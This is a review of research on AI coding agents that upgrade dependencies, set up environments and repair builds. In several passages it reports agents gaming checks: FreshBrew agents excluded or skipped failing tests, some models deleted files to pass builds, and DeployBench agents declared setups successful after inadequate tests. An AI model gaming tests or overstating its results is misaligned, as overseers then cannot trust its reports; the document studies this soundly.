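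Chen and colleagues built BBCBench around the same difficulty. It has 100 upgrades of Python and JavaScript projects in which a package's behavior changed, each with a developer-style repair that also updates the tests. They made the set deliberately hard by dropping any case whose error message pointed to the place that needed editing.

In most of their failed runs, agents that received no information about the upgrade never identified the function whose behavior had changed. Reading all the changes to the package is impractical because the two versions differ by a median of 115,866 lines. A failing test uses a median of five functions from the package, three of which have changed.

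The BBCFixer system narrows the search for the cause of a test failure by running the test with both the old and new versions of the package. It records every call into the package and compares the returned values. For example, a test might call a function that formats dates and then one that builds a page from the result. Both calls return something different under the new version, but the second differs only because it received a different date. BBCFixer picks the earlier call, then keeps only the parts of the package's changes that mention the date function.

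With two inexpensive models, qwen3-coder and GLM-4.5-Air, the evidence from BBCFixer raised the average pass rate by up to 17 percent and cut the number of steps per successful repair by up to 27 percent, relative to an agent without it. The gain came mostly from cases where BBCFixer found the right function. Supplying the location therefore helps with these failures too, but an ordinary error message doesn't contain it, so somebody has to build a tool that finds it.

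### Does reading the documentation help?

The GitLab and TinkerPop changes were both in official upgrade guides that the agents could have read. But the agents that read more documentation in DepBench didn't score higher. GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI consulted documentation, release notes or migration guides in 18 of its 203 runs and passed 100 tasks. The same model in Codex did so in 97 runs and passed 99 tasks. Gemini in Claude Code did so most often, in 120 runs, and passed 57 tasks.

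These are totals for each pairing, so they can't show whether a lookup helped with a given task. Agents may turn to documentation mainly when they are stuck. They can also inspect the new package on the machine, and GPT-5.5 looked at its code or types in 151 runs with Copilot CLI and 172 with Codex.

How information about an upgrade is presented may matter more than whether an agent has it. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 95 major upgrades of ten popular packages, such as moving JUnit, a Java testing tool, from version 4 to 5. Its benchmark is also named DepBench, but the tasks are different. Adding the raw changelog to the prompt lowered pass rates by up to 10.5 points for a single model call and up to 23.2 points for agents. Changelogs mix a few relevant changes with many that don't affect the project. With the raw text, one single-call setup returned no usable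 patch in 32 of the 95 cases.

Yang and colleagues' system first turns the same text into a short list of migration rules, such as "replace `@Before` with `@BeforeEach`". It then searches the project for the affected places and has a model write one patch. GPT-5.5 passed 89.5 percent of the tasks this way, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82.1 percent.

That is far above the 49.3 percent that GPT-5.5 reached on Luo and colleagues' tasks, and the choice of packages probably accounts for much of the difference. Yang and colleagues chose well-documented upgrades of famous packages, which the models have probably seen many times in training. Each task also comes with about ten source files as context, and the developers' patches change a median of ten files, so much of the work of finding the files to change may already be done. Even so, the system solved only 65 to 70 percent of the upgrades that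 change how a whole program is organized, such as the move from version 2 to version 3 of the web framework Vue.

*SWE-Chain* (2026) adds some support from a different task, in which agents write a Python package's next release instead of adapting a project to it. On one chain of pytest releases, Claude Opus 4.7 met 44.5 percent of the new requirements and broke many existing functions when it worked from raw release notes and linked discussions. With a cleaned-up specification, it met 66.1 percent and broke few. Over all 12 chains, it averaged 60.8 percent, the highest of nine pairings tested in April and May 2026.

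Luo and colleagues tried a lighter remedy. DepUpgrader is a set of general instructions that an agent reads before it starts:

1. Confirm that the manifest and lockfile contain the target version.
2. Read the documentation for that version, or the installed package, and write down each old call, its replacement and the evidence for it.
3. Search the project for every affected place, including wrappers.
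4. Make the smallest consistent set of edits.
5. Run the build and tests again, then search for old calls that remain.

With GPT-5.5, the instructions raised Copilot CLI from 100 to 115 solved tasks (56.7 percent) and Codex from 99 to 105 (51.7 percent). Luo and colleagues call the work preliminary. They wrote the instructions after studying failures on these same tasks, so testing them on new upgrades would give better evidence. Codex's gain of six tasks could be due to chance, and the paper reports no statistical test of either gain.

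The scores may also be out of date. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for the repairs. They used GPT-6 Astra, which is a generation newer, to settle disputed labels, but they report no repair scores for it.

### Moving a project to a newer Java

Upgrading the language itself may require changes to the build tools, the packages and the project's own code. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on moving Java projects from version 8 to version 17 or 21. The team found 6,554 popular projects that built and passed their tests on Java 8. Of those, 4,808 also built on Java 17 without changes. From the other 1,746, the team kept 228 with a suitable licence and tests that run at least half of the code.

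The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, migrated 52.3 percent of the projects to Java 17 and 49.8 percent to Java 21. GPT-4.1 reached 47.1 percent on Java 17, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 10.7 percent. All three models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenRewrite, a tool that only makes changes somebody has written a rule for, got 54.4 percent of the projects to compile but only 7.0 percent to pass their tests. Its makers intend it as an aid for developers rather than a full replacement.

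Gemini's score depends a lot on what counts as success. It got 79.8 percent of the projects to compile and 63.2 percent to pass their tests. Its final score is 52.3 percent, which doesn't count a project as a success if the share of code that its tests run fell by more than five percentage points.

The team added this last condition because an agent can make a build pass by removing whatever fails. In DaisyDiff, Gemini changed the build settings to exclude the two tests that didn't work on Java 17. In another project, GPT-4.1 edited a test so that it would be skipped on newer versions of Java. In about one in six of Gemini's apparent successes, the tests covered less of the program than before, and these would have counted without the condition.

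In the 50 migrations that May and colleagues examined by hand, honest changes never lowered coverage by more than 2.5 points, but many dishonest ones also stayed below the check's five-point limit. An agent may therefore have switched off tests in some of the 52.3 percent.

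## Setting up a working environment from a bare system

The upgrade studies started from projects that already ran, but setup starts from only a copy of a project's code and a Linux machine with almost nothing installed. To get the project running, an agent has to install system packages, a version of the programming language, the project's packages and any services the project needs, such as a database.

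The models in CI-Repair-Bench had a single patch for each of its 32 environment failures and repaired few of them. Setup benchmarks cover well over a thousand projects, and most of their agents can run commands, read the output and try again. Scores on these benchmarks are much higher, but they depend heavily on how each benchmark defines a working setup.

### Weak feedback and leftover packages

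A package manager can install a package correctly and still leave the project broken, as happened with the wrong version of Node in DataHub. Li and colleagues give another example from the Auralis project. The Python package `sounddevice` was installed but failed to import because the machine lacked PortAudio, the system library it uses to play and record sound.

A failed installation can also change the machine. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2025) call this pollution in *Repo2Run*. When they ran `pip install cupy` on a machine without a working copy of CUDA (Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips), the command failed but left `numpy` and `fastrlock` installed. A failed installation of `texthero` left 41 packages. The paper lists 30 packages that leave others behind when their installation fails.

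A failed installation command can leave packages behind, and a later command may clash with them or work only because they are there. The agent's record of its commands then no longer matches the state of the machine. A setup usually produces a Dockerfile, a list of commands from which the program Docker builds a container. If the Dockerfile includes only the commands that succeeded, the container will lack the leftover packages, but if it also includes the failed command, the build will stop there.

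Hu and colleagues' agent saves a snapshot of the container before each command that might change it, and restores the snapshot if the command fails. Removing this feature only slightly lowered the number of projects it set up, from 361 to 351 out of 420. How the agent produces the Dockerfile matters far more. Ordinary code translates the successful commands into a Dockerfile by fixed rules. When the team instead asked the model to write the Dockerfile from the same history, only 58 projects worked.

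### Early benchmarks and their definitions of success

Three of the early benchmarks, Installamatic, ExecutionAgent and Repo2Run (Hu and colleagues), came with setup agents of the same name. Installamatic's agent reads a project's documentation and writes a Dockerfile, while ExecutionAgent's runs one command at a time. SetupBench has 93 tasks, 54 of which involve setting up a project. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 329 projects in Python and 665 in Java and Kotlin.

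| Benchmark | Projects | A setup succeeds if | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installamatic | 40 | at least one test passes | 21 projects (52%) |
| ExecutionAgent | 50 | the tests give the expected numbers of passes, failures and skips | 33 projects (66%) |
| Repo2Run | 420 | pytest can run the tests, whatever their results | 361 projects (86.0%) |
| SetupBench, project setup | 54 | a command chosen for the project reports success | 57.4% |
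| EnvBench, Python | 329 | a static check finds no missing imports | 6.7% |
| EnvBench, Java and Kotlin | 665 | the project compiles | 29.5% |

The Repo2Run and EnvBench results both come from GPT-4o, so the gap between 86.0 and 6.7 percent has little to do with the model.

EnvBench is hard partly because Eliseeva and colleagues removed the easy projects. They first ran two fixed scripts, with no language model, and dropped the projects that the scripts set up, which were 62 of 391 Python projects and 309 of 977 Java and Kotlin projects. If their best agent had also set up those projects, its scores on the full set would have been about 21 percent for Python and 52 percent for Java and Kotlin. The Python check counts one unresolved import anywhere in the code as a failure, but it never runs the project.

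Repo2Run's success rule is generous. Hu and colleagues counted how many tests passed in the environments their agent had built for 50 randomly sampled projects. All the tests passed in 17 projects (34 percent), and at least half passed in 31. The researchers argue, fairly, that tests can fail because of bugs in the project. But in 15 projects, fewer than a tenth of the tests passed. An 86 percent success rate implies about 7 outright failures among 50 projects, so in about 8 of those 15 the tests presumably ran and nearly all failed.

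A stricter rule gives a much lower rate. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) counts a setup only if at least 95 percent of the tests pass. Its system met that standard for 514 of 2,377 Python projects (22 percent). Unlike the others, the system ignores any package released after the date of the code, which keeps a new release from breaking an old project. It gets only four rounds of repair because it is meant to produce benchmark tasks in bulk, so an agent allowed more rounds would probably do better.

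The same agent can get very different scores on the same projects. ExecutionAgent's published result with GPT-4o-mini is 33 of 50 projects set up, but *EnvPilot* reports that it set up 9 with the same model. *EnvPilot* gave it one attempt per project instead of three, but accepted any run in which the tests finished, whatever their results, which ought to be easier to satisfy. *EnvPilot* was also comparing it with a new system of its own, so there was little reason to tune it.

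General coding agents show a similar spread. SWE-agent with GPT-4o set up only 9.0 percent of the Repo2Run projects, mostly because its Dockerfiles didn't build. In the EnvPilot experiments, an adapted SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) set up 62.5 percent of 112 projects in nine languages, where it only had to get the tests running in its own container. The newer model probably helped, but so did the easier requirement.

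People have trouble with these projects too. Eight professional developers averaged 21 minutes per project on a sample of the Repo2Run projects, while the agent averaged 29 minutes on its successful runs. None of the developers could set up any of the eight sampled projects that the agent had failed on.

### HerAgent: going back to the right point

Li and colleagues built HerAgent, published in its current form in November 2026, to control how far an agent goes back after a failure. An agent that undoes one command at a time keeps older mistakes. One that rewrites its whole script throws away the parts that worked and may put new errors into them. HerAgent divides the setup into blocks instead:

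1. The agent reads the project's files, using only commands that change nothing, to find the languages, build files and tests.
2. The model writes the whole setup as a series of blocks. Each block does one job, such as installing system packages or the language, and has its own check. The check for a block that prepares the test tools might be whether pytest can list the tests.
3. HerAgent runs a block and its check. If both succeed, it saves the state of the container as a checkpoint and moves on.
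4. If a block fails, the model tries fixes in the running container. When one works, HerAgent writes it back into the block's script, returns to the last checkpoint and runs the corrected block from there. It saves a new checkpoint only if this run succeeds.
5. If the model concludes that an earlier block caused the failure, HerAgent returns to the checkpoint before that block and discards all the later ones.
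6. After the last block, HerAgent runs the full series again in a clean container.

The last step is there because work in a live container leaves changes that a script doesn't contain, such as a cached package, a changed folder or a setting typed in by hand. A setup can depend on one of these without anyone noticing.

The setup of Cassandra, a database, illustrates the fifth step. The fifth block of the setup failed when a basic command of the administration tool didn't work. The model traced the fault to the third block, which had installed a development copy of Cassandra's Python driver. HerAgent went back to the checkpoint after the second block, replaced the driver with a released version, added some missing packages and reran the third, fourth and fifth blocks. An agent working one command at a time would tend to keep adjusting the administration tool.

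Such returns to an earlier block are rare. Li and colleagues count 20 across their four benchmarks, 14 of which ended in a working setup. Most repairs stay within one block. Depending on the benchmark, 65 to 94 percent of these are in the blocks that install the project's packages or prepare its tests.

### Scores with three attempts

Li and colleagues compared HerAgent with earlier systems on the same underlying model, then ran it again with GPT-5.4 (March 2026). HerAgent's scores are any@3.

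| Benchmark | Earlier system | HerAgent, same model | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installamatic | 52.0% (Installamatic, GPT-4o-mini) | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| SetupBench | 46.3% (OpenHands, GPT-4.1) | 70.4% | 90.7% |
| Repo2Run | 86.0% (Repo2Run, GPT-4o) | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| ExecutionAgent | 66.0% (ExecutionAgent, GPT-4o-mini) | 70.0% | 80.0% |

The earlier systems had different numbers of attempts. Installamatic had ten per project and still did much worse than HerAgent, so that comparison is, if anything, unfair to HerAgent. On SetupBench, the bias may favor HerAgent. Li and colleagues don't say how many attempts OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, had. It set up 25 of the 54 projects. With the same model, HerAgent set up 26, 34 and 35 projects in its three rounds, and 38 different projects in at least one round. If OpenHands had only one attempt, it should be compared with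 HerAgent's average round, which puts it about 12 percentage points behind instead of 24. HerAgent's first round set up only one more project than OpenHands.

The paper also reports each round separately, and how many projects succeeded every time:

| Benchmark and model | Each of three rounds | At least one round | All three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetupBench (54), GPT-4.1 | 48.1%, 63.0%, 64.8% | 38 | 22 |
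| SetupBench (54), GPT-5.4 | 68.5%, 75.9%, 74.1% | 49 | 25 |
| Repo2Run (420), GPT-4o | 56.9%, 76.7%, 78.1% | 366 | 195 |
| Repo2Run (420), GPT-5.4 | 75.2%, 86.0%, 85.7% | 395 | 257 |
| Installamatic (40), GPT-4o-mini | 55.0%, 75.0%, 77.5% | 34 | 20 |
| Installamatic (40), GPT-5.4 | 75.0%, 75.0%, 90.0% | 37 | 22 |
| ExecutionAgent (50), GPT-4o-mini | 66.0%, 52.0%, 64.0% | 35 | 22 |
| ExecutionAgent (50), GPT-5.4 | 68.0%, 64.0%, 70.0% | 40 | 23 |

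On SetupBench, GPT-5.4 set up 49 projects (90.7 percent) successfully at least once in three attempts, but only 25 (46 percent) every time. A single attempt worked about 73 percent of the time, so that is the rate to expect from running the agent once. The 90.7 percent figure applies to someone who can make three attempts and tell which of them worked. The agent's own checks aren't fully reliable for this, because they approved 96.3 percent of the setups while the benchmark accepted 90.7 percent.

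The newer model improved the any@3 scores, which count projects set up at least once in three rounds, far more than it improved reliability. On SetupBench, any@3 rose from 38 to 49, while the number of projects set up in all three rounds rose from 22 to 25. The all-three count rose by only two on Installamatic and one on ExecutionAgent, but on Repo2Run it rose from 195 to 257.

These counts may be too pessimistic. The first round has a lower count than the third in seven of the eight rows, and with GPT-4o on Repo2Run the gap is 89 projects, far too many for chance if the rounds were exact repeats. Something else probably changed between rounds, perhaps the state of the network or the software, and Li and colleagues don't explain it. Any project that failed only because of conditions in the first round is missing from the all-three count.

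Other systems' results also vary between runs. EnvPilot's agent set up 78, 84 and 87 of its 112 projects in three runs, even with the model's randomness set to its minimum.

### Which parts of HerAgent matter

Li and colleagues replaced parts of HerAgent and ran each version on SetupBench with GPT-5.4. The first column of figures gives the share of projects for which every step worked in the live container. The second gives the share whose script then worked in a clean container, and the third gives the share that also passed the benchmark's own check.

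| Version | Live container | Clean replay | Benchmark's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HerAgent | 96.3% | 96.3% | 90.7% |
| Single commands instead of blocks, with fixes written back | 88.9% | 87.0% | 77.8% |
| Failed blocks rewritten instead of repaired | 96.3% | 90.7% | 74.1% |
| Single commands, with the failed one undone | 70.4% | 68.5% | 53.7% |
| Eight arbitrary chunks instead of blocks | 72.2% | 68.5% | 48.1% |
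| Whole script rewritten after each failure | 55.6% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| Blocks, but fixes not written back | 66.7% | 37.0% | 25.9% |

The largest drop comes from leaving the fixes out of the script. In that version, 36 of the 54 projects worked in the live container, but only 20 worked when HerAgent ran the script from the beginning, and 14 passed the benchmark's check. A benchmark that accepted the live container would have scored the same agent more than twice as high.

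Part of this result is nearly true by definition, since a script without its fixes is the script that failed. The result mostly measures how many setups need fixing, and most do. Only 38 percent of HerAgent's successful runs on SetupBench needed no repair. This version also lost 16 projects relative to the full system before the replay, and Li and colleagues don't say why.

The case for blocks is weaker. An agent that ran single commands and wrote its fixes back succeeded on 42 projects (77.8 percent), compared with 49 when using blocks. It cost 17 cents per task instead of 31 and took 5 minutes instead of 21. Two rounds of the same system can differ by four projects, so part of the seven-project gap could be chance. Blocks cut in arbitrary places did much worse than single commands, so blocks are useful only if they follow the jobs in the setup.

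### Why setups still fail

Li and colleagues sorted 904 records of failed setups by cause, after leaving out 115 caused by outside conditions such as network faults, missing credentials or missing hardware.

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing packages or build tools | 45.6% |
| Conflicting packages | 17.5% |
| Errors in the agent's own scripts | 12.5% |
| Wrong way of running the tests | 12.5% |
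| Missing system libraries or programs | 6.3% |
| Wrong version of the language or compiler | 4.6% |
| Tests lacking data or settings | 1.0% |

The first two categories make up 63.1 percent, so dependencies are the main remaining problem by this count. The two researchers who assigned the causes agreed on 70 percent of the cases before discussing them.

Other studies have found different causes of failure. EnvPilot attributes 15 of the 25 failures in its best run (60 percent) to the toolchain, meaning the compiler, language version and similar tools. In one, the agent tried to build a project with a Rust compiler that was too old. In another, it installed the package manager pnpm, but later commands couldn't find it because the agent hadn't updated the list of folders the shell searches for programs. Of the 59 projects that Hu and colleagues' agent couldn't set up, 24 ran out of time during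 the tests and 21 needed better hardware.

The choice of projects explains some of this. About three-quarters of HerAgent's failed runs were on the two Python-only benchmarks, where the language itself is seldom the main difficulty. EnvPilot's projects are spread evenly over nine languages, including C, C++ and Rust. The categories also overlap. Li and colleagues count the absence of `mesonpy`, a Python build tool, as a missing dependency, but another researcher could reasonably call it a toolchain problem. The 63.1 percent figure therefore describes setup failures in Python fairly well but is a poor guide to those in compiled languages.

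Some failures cannot be fixed by changing the environment. In one project, pytest stopped with a syntax error when it tried to load a template file that had a placeholder in place of a package name. Installing more packages would not have helped, because the agent needed to run the tests differently.

### Running an experiment from a research paper

Passing one test or listing the tests is weak evidence that a project works. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an agent a research paper, its code and a fresh cloud machine, and requires it to set up the machine so that a particular experiment from the paper will run. The agent can't use Docker. The 51 papers date from 2008 to 2025 and cover machine learning, computer systems and other sciences. Twenty-two need a GPU, the kind of chip most machine learning runs on, and the machine comes without GPU drivers. Five require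 compiling a Linux kernel and starting it inside a virtual machine.

A hidden script then runs a short version of the experiment, such as one pass over the training data, and checks the output. The team first set up all 51 by hand, which shows that every task is possible.

Each of five models had one attempt per task, using OpenHands:

| Model | Tasks solved, of 51 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 (51.0%) |
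| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 (47.1%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 (27.5%) |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 (11.8%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 (7.8%) |

HerAgent with GPT-5.4 reached 94.0 percent on Repo2Run, where pytest only has to collect the tests, and 92.5 percent on Installamatic, where one test has to pass. Comparing those figures with 51.0 percent exaggerates the effect of the stricter check, because the projects, models and software also differ, and HerAgent had three attempts.

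DeployBench's hidden check has two layers. The first looks for common faults such as missing packages, compilation errors and crashes, and the second checks whether the experiment produced what it should. Of the 181 failed runs, 99 passed the first layer. If Wang and colleagues had used only that layer, the average success rate over the five models would have been 68 percent instead of 29.

In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent ended the run before reaching any limit. It recorded the setup as a success in 60 of these and as a partial success in another 32. GPT-5.3-Codex ended its run early on AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. It installed the paper's library, tested it on a toy model it had written, and stopped when the test passed. The paper's experiment also needs a set of packages for loading real language models, which the toy test didn't use, and the hidden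 script immediately failed on a missing module.

An agent setting up an environment from a bare system has to devise its own check, whereas a linter provides one that somebody else wrote. The agent's check tends to be too easy. In all 12 failures where GPT-5.3-Codex stopped by itself, it had run a real test of the software, but the test covered the wrong thing or too little.

Setting up old software can require repairing its code. SILT, a storage system from 2011, relies on features that the library TBB has since removed. GPT-5.3-Codex got it running by writing a 52-line file that imitates the old features and editing eight other files. GPT-5.4 Mini fixed the simpler errors but gave up on the missing TBB features, and accurately reported a partial result.

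As in CI runs, tasks are much harder when they combine several faults. The 19 tasks that all five models failed had an average of 3.5 kinds of fault, such as a wrong library version and a missing driver, compared with 2.6 for tasks that only some models solved.

DeployBench evaluates the machine as the agent left it, so a setup that depends on leftover packages can pass even if nobody could reproduce it. The time limits of 10 to 60 minutes also matter for tasks that involve compiling large programs.

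### Services, credentials and newer models

Li and colleagues warn that their four benchmarks may not represent projects that need GPUs, private credentials, paid services or several machines working together. They also used only the 54 project-setup tasks in SetupBench, which presumably leaves out most tasks that involve starting databases and background services. EnvBench has no projects with their own Docker files, and such projects often need more than one service. DeployBench covers GPUs but accepts only papers whose code and data are public, and none of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can cope with a missing password.

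*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on services and uses newer models. In each of its 136 tasks, an agent writes or repairs the configuration that runs a small application, often with a database or other services. The application has to start, connect to its services and stay healthy. Some tasks use Kubernetes, a system that runs and restarts containers. The grader shuts down everything the agent started and rebuilds it from the agent's configuration files alone, so a container that the agent started by hand doesn't count.

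With one attempt per task, Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 75.0 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 72.8 percent, and GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both solved 69.9 percent. The difference between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 is small enough to be chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest of the seven models, solved 52.9 percent.

Only 52 of the 313 failures happened because something wouldn't build. In 110, everything built but the application never reached a stable running state, and in 97 it ran but gave wrong answers or raised the wrong alarms. The remaining 54 broke some other requirement, such as the number of copies to run. A successful build, like a successful installation, is therefore weak evidence that the application works. Ding and colleagues also showed that a fake health check, which always reports that the application is well, passes the test for a stable state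 and is exposed only by later tests.

The models averaged 82.0 percent when repairing a broken configuration and 51.3 percent when writing a new one. The two groups contain different tasks, so this doesn't prove that repair is easier. GPT-5-mini repaired only 3 percent of environment failures in CI-Repair-Bench, but the models here are newer, they can run commands and look at the results, and the fault is in the configuration files. Ding and colleagues also made each broken configuration by planting faults in a working one, so a small edit is often enough. Failures in real projects, where nobody knows whether a small edit will be enough, could be much harder.

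None of these models was the newest by December 2026, and research on setup lags behind model releases. *EnvAgent*, published in November 2026, tests its system against Claude Code with Claude Opus 4 and Codex with GPT-4.1, both from the spring of 2025. The best indication of what a stronger model can do is a small trial by Ding and colleagues with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It solved 11 of 12 tasks in a first set, and the twelfth had a flaw in its instructions. It also solved four of the ten tasks that all seven models had failed, though on an earlier version of the benchmark.

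## Compiler errors caused by the toolchain or the hardware

A compiler can reject a line that has nothing wrong with it. *PhantomRun*, a paper on a repair system for embedded software, gives an example from a program for a small circuit board. The program sets up a light under the name `LED_BLUE`. The library for that board defines `LED_RED` but not `LED_BLUE`, so the compiler reported an undeclared name on line 7 and suggested `LED_RED`. The system replaced the name, and the build passed.

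The error appears on line 7, but its cause is a mismatch between the code and the board. The same line would compile for a board with a blue light. A programmer could also have added a definition for this board or compiled different code for each board. Replacing the name is the smallest edit, but if the project supports other boards, the program may now use the wrong light on them. PhantomRun only checks that the build passes, so it would accept the edit even if that happened.

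When a programmer misspells a variable, the error and its cause are in the same place. They can be in different places when a header (a file that tells the compiler what a library offers) is missing, when the code moves to a different processor, or when a tool is out of date. The claim that models repair local faults best could mean that they need an error message that gives a location, or that they need the cause to be in the code. Most ordinary compiler errors meet both conditions, so testing models on them can't show which one matters.

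### Compiler errors in four embedded projects

PhantomRun covers four projects: OpenIPC (firmware for network cameras), one that supports STM32 microcontrollers, and two small operating systems for devices, RTEMS and Zephyr. The team collected 10,014 proposed changes that had failed CI. Of these, 1,000 had failed during the build, and the team reproduced 4,248 compilation errors from them, 89 percent of which came from RTEMS and Zephyr.

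For each error, the system rebuilds the original CI environment and gives a model the log, the source file, the faulty lines and an example of how a person fixed a similar error. The model returns replacement lines and the system reruns the build, with up to five attempts per error. The four models (CodeLlama, CodeT5+, Falcon and Bloom) date from 2022 and 2023 and have 7 billion parameters each.

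CodeLlama did best, repairing 45 percent of the errors in Zephyr when the example came from Zephyr and 41 percent when it came from other projects. Its rates for RTEMS were 35 and 31 percent. The paper's results for CodeLlama by cause add up to 1,669 repairs, or 39 percent of all the errors.

| Cause, as the paper labels it | Errors | Repaired by CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Environment setup | 413 | 267 (65%) |
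| Syntax | 661 | 346 (52%) |
| Dependency unrelated to hardware | 439 | 189 (43%) |
| Compiler configuration | 134 | 46 (34%) |
| Hardware dependency | 2,601 | 821 (32%) |

GPT-5-mini repaired only 3 percent of environment failures in CI-Repair-Bench. This category covers missing build tools and failed package installations, and it's hard to see how replacing a few lines of source code would supply a missing tool. The paper doesn't explain how the successful repairs worked. Some of these builds may have passed only because the system ran them again.

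The labels may also be wrong. The team assigned them by matching patterns in the first error that stopped each build and in the command that triggered it, so they partly describe where an error appeared. The paper's example of a dependency error unrelated to hardware is a function that one line declares as returning nothing and another defines as returning a number. This is an ordinary inconsistency within the code, and changing one word fixed it.

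Most of the successful edits were small. The most common size was two changed lines (31 percent), which usually means one line was replaced with another. Another 15 percent had a size of zero, but these can include large changes because the team counted the deletion of a whole file as zero lines. They did this because models sometimes delete files just to pass the check. In RTEMS, 35 percent of the repairs had size zero. One of them removed 46 files, which was correct because the code was described as obsolete in a note in the log.

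A small, old model repaired 821 errors that the paper traces to a board or processor, almost a third of all such errors. This is evidence against the idea that models can fix only faults that begin in the code. It is still consistent with the idea that models need a location and a small edit. For example, the `LED_BLUE` error needed one new word on the line the compiler reported, so it meets the definition of a localized tool-enforced failure.

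The cause still seems to matter. CodeLlama repaired 52 percent of syntax errors but only 32 percent of hardware errors, although the compiler often gives a line number for both. The repair sizes don't show how many hardware errors need larger changes, because they cover only successful repairs and the paper doesn't break them down by cause.

### Moving packages between processors

A processor's instruction set is the list of commands it can execute. Most desktop computers and servers use x86_64, the instruction set of Intel and AMD chips. Phones, newer Apple computers and many cloud servers use aarch64, the 64-bit version of Arm.

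In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) argue that translating compiled programs is no longer the hard part of moving software to a new instruction set, because a company can now recompile nearly everything from source. They analyzed almost 40,000 commits from Google's move from x86 to Arm. Google automated many of the steps, and the researchers conclude that AI can do much of the remaining work, though some tasks are still difficult.

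*Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Build-bench, a benchmark that tests models on this kind of work. The researchers took Linux packages that built on one processor architecture, x86_64 or aarch64, and rebuilt them on the other using the Open Build Service, a public system for building packages. They kept 163 packages that failed only on aarch64 and 105 that failed only on x86_64.

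Each model could read and edit a package's files, upload the package and check whether it built. It had three rounds of up to 20 of these actions, and could upload more than once in a round. If a round ended without a working build, the next one started with the new log and a record of the earlier edits. The table shows the share of packages repaired by the end of each round.

| Model | To aarch64 (163): rounds 1, 2, 3 | To x86_64 (105): rounds 1, 2, 3 |
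|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.8%, 48.5%, 63.2% | 11.4%, 16.2%, 29.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.3%, 20.2%, 28.8% | 12.4%, 18.1%, 26.7% |
| Qwen3-max | 6.1%, 9.8%, 17.2% | 1.0%, 1.0%, 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9%, 12.9%, 13.5% | 1.0%, 8.6%, 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8%, 9.8%, 9.8% | 4.8%, 4.8%, 5.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.7%, 6.1%, 8.0% | 1.0%, 1.0%, 3.8% |

With the log but no tools or feedback, GPT-5 repaired 10 of the 163 packages that failed on aarch64. With tools, it repaired 60 in the first round, 19 in the second and 24 in the third. The team set the limit at three rounds after testing Qwen3-max, which gained little from a fourth and fifth. GPT-5 repaired more packages in the third round than in the second, so it might have repaired more with extra rounds.

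Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically edited files only in the first round, then in later rounds inspected them again and uploaded the package unchanged. It used less than a fifth as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as GPT-5, so its low score may be partly due to how early it stopped making changes.

The models got these scores by rewriting each faulty file in full. When GPT-5 wrote patches instead, its success rate on ports to x86_64 rose from 30 to 40 percent. Most of the other models did worse with patches, partly because a patch with a formatting mistake may not apply.

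GPT-5's repair rate was about twice as high for packages moved to aarch64 as for packages moved to x86_64. The researchers suggest that models saw more porting to Arm in training. The mix of failures also differs, as the published rates imply that compiler flags or similar settings caused 42 of the 163 failures on aarch64, compared with about 3 of the 105 on x86_64. GPT-5 repaired 34 of the 42, but these failures explain little of the difference, because without them its repair rates are still about 57 percent on aarch64 and 28 percent on x86_64.

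### Which errors GPT-5 repaired

On aarch64, GPT-5 repaired 81 percent of the flag errors and 73 percent of the failures in build scripts and linker settings. It repaired only 54 percent of the errors involving mismatched types or missing headers, whose messages usually include a file and line number. It repaired 47 percent of the failures from missing or incompatible dependencies, but there were only 15 of these.

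A flag error may be easy to fix because the compiler prints the flag it rejects. The build of texmath, a Haskell library for converting mathematical formulas, failed because version 9.10.2 of the Haskell compiler didn't recognize `-fobject-determinism`. The flag came from a shared set of packaging macros outside the package. GPT-5 changed texmath's build recipe, the file that tells the build service how to make the package, rather than the compiler or the macros.

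GPT-5 first turned off the inherited flags, but the build failed again. In the second round, it added commands that refresh the system's list of libraries after installation, but the build still failed. In the third round, it rewrote those commands in another form, and the build passed. In a separate run with patches, it wrote a short script that removes the unwanted flag before calling the compiler, which worked in the first round.

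The texmath build failed because the compiler didn't recognize a flag. Zhao and colleagues describe this failure as specific to the processor architecture, but such a mismatch between two tools could happen on any processor. Another of their examples, python-ironic-inspector-client, failed because Python packages were missing. So Build-bench seems to test mismatched tools and packages at least as much as differences between processors.

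Eight of the 268 failures happened because the build machine shut down or something similar went wrong, and GPT-5's published rates imply that it repaired four of them. For those four, running the build again was probably enough, since editing a package can't keep its build machine running.

*A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment, so it isn't a replication. The 268 packages, the six models and the code repository are the same, the success rates match to the second decimal place, and the teams overlap. The paper adds that the models ran without extended reasoning, which probably lowered some of their success rates.

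### Where maintainers make the repair

Much of the same team later built a repair system, *EvidenT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), and tested it on 219 packages that had failed on RISC-V, a newer instruction set. EvidenT looks up similar past failures and keeps a list of edits that didn't work, with an instruction not to repeat them. It repaired 118 packages (53.9 percent), compared with 45 for earlier agents and 4 for a model that only read the log. It also repaired 33 of 79 packages on aarch64 and 39 of 83 on x86_64.

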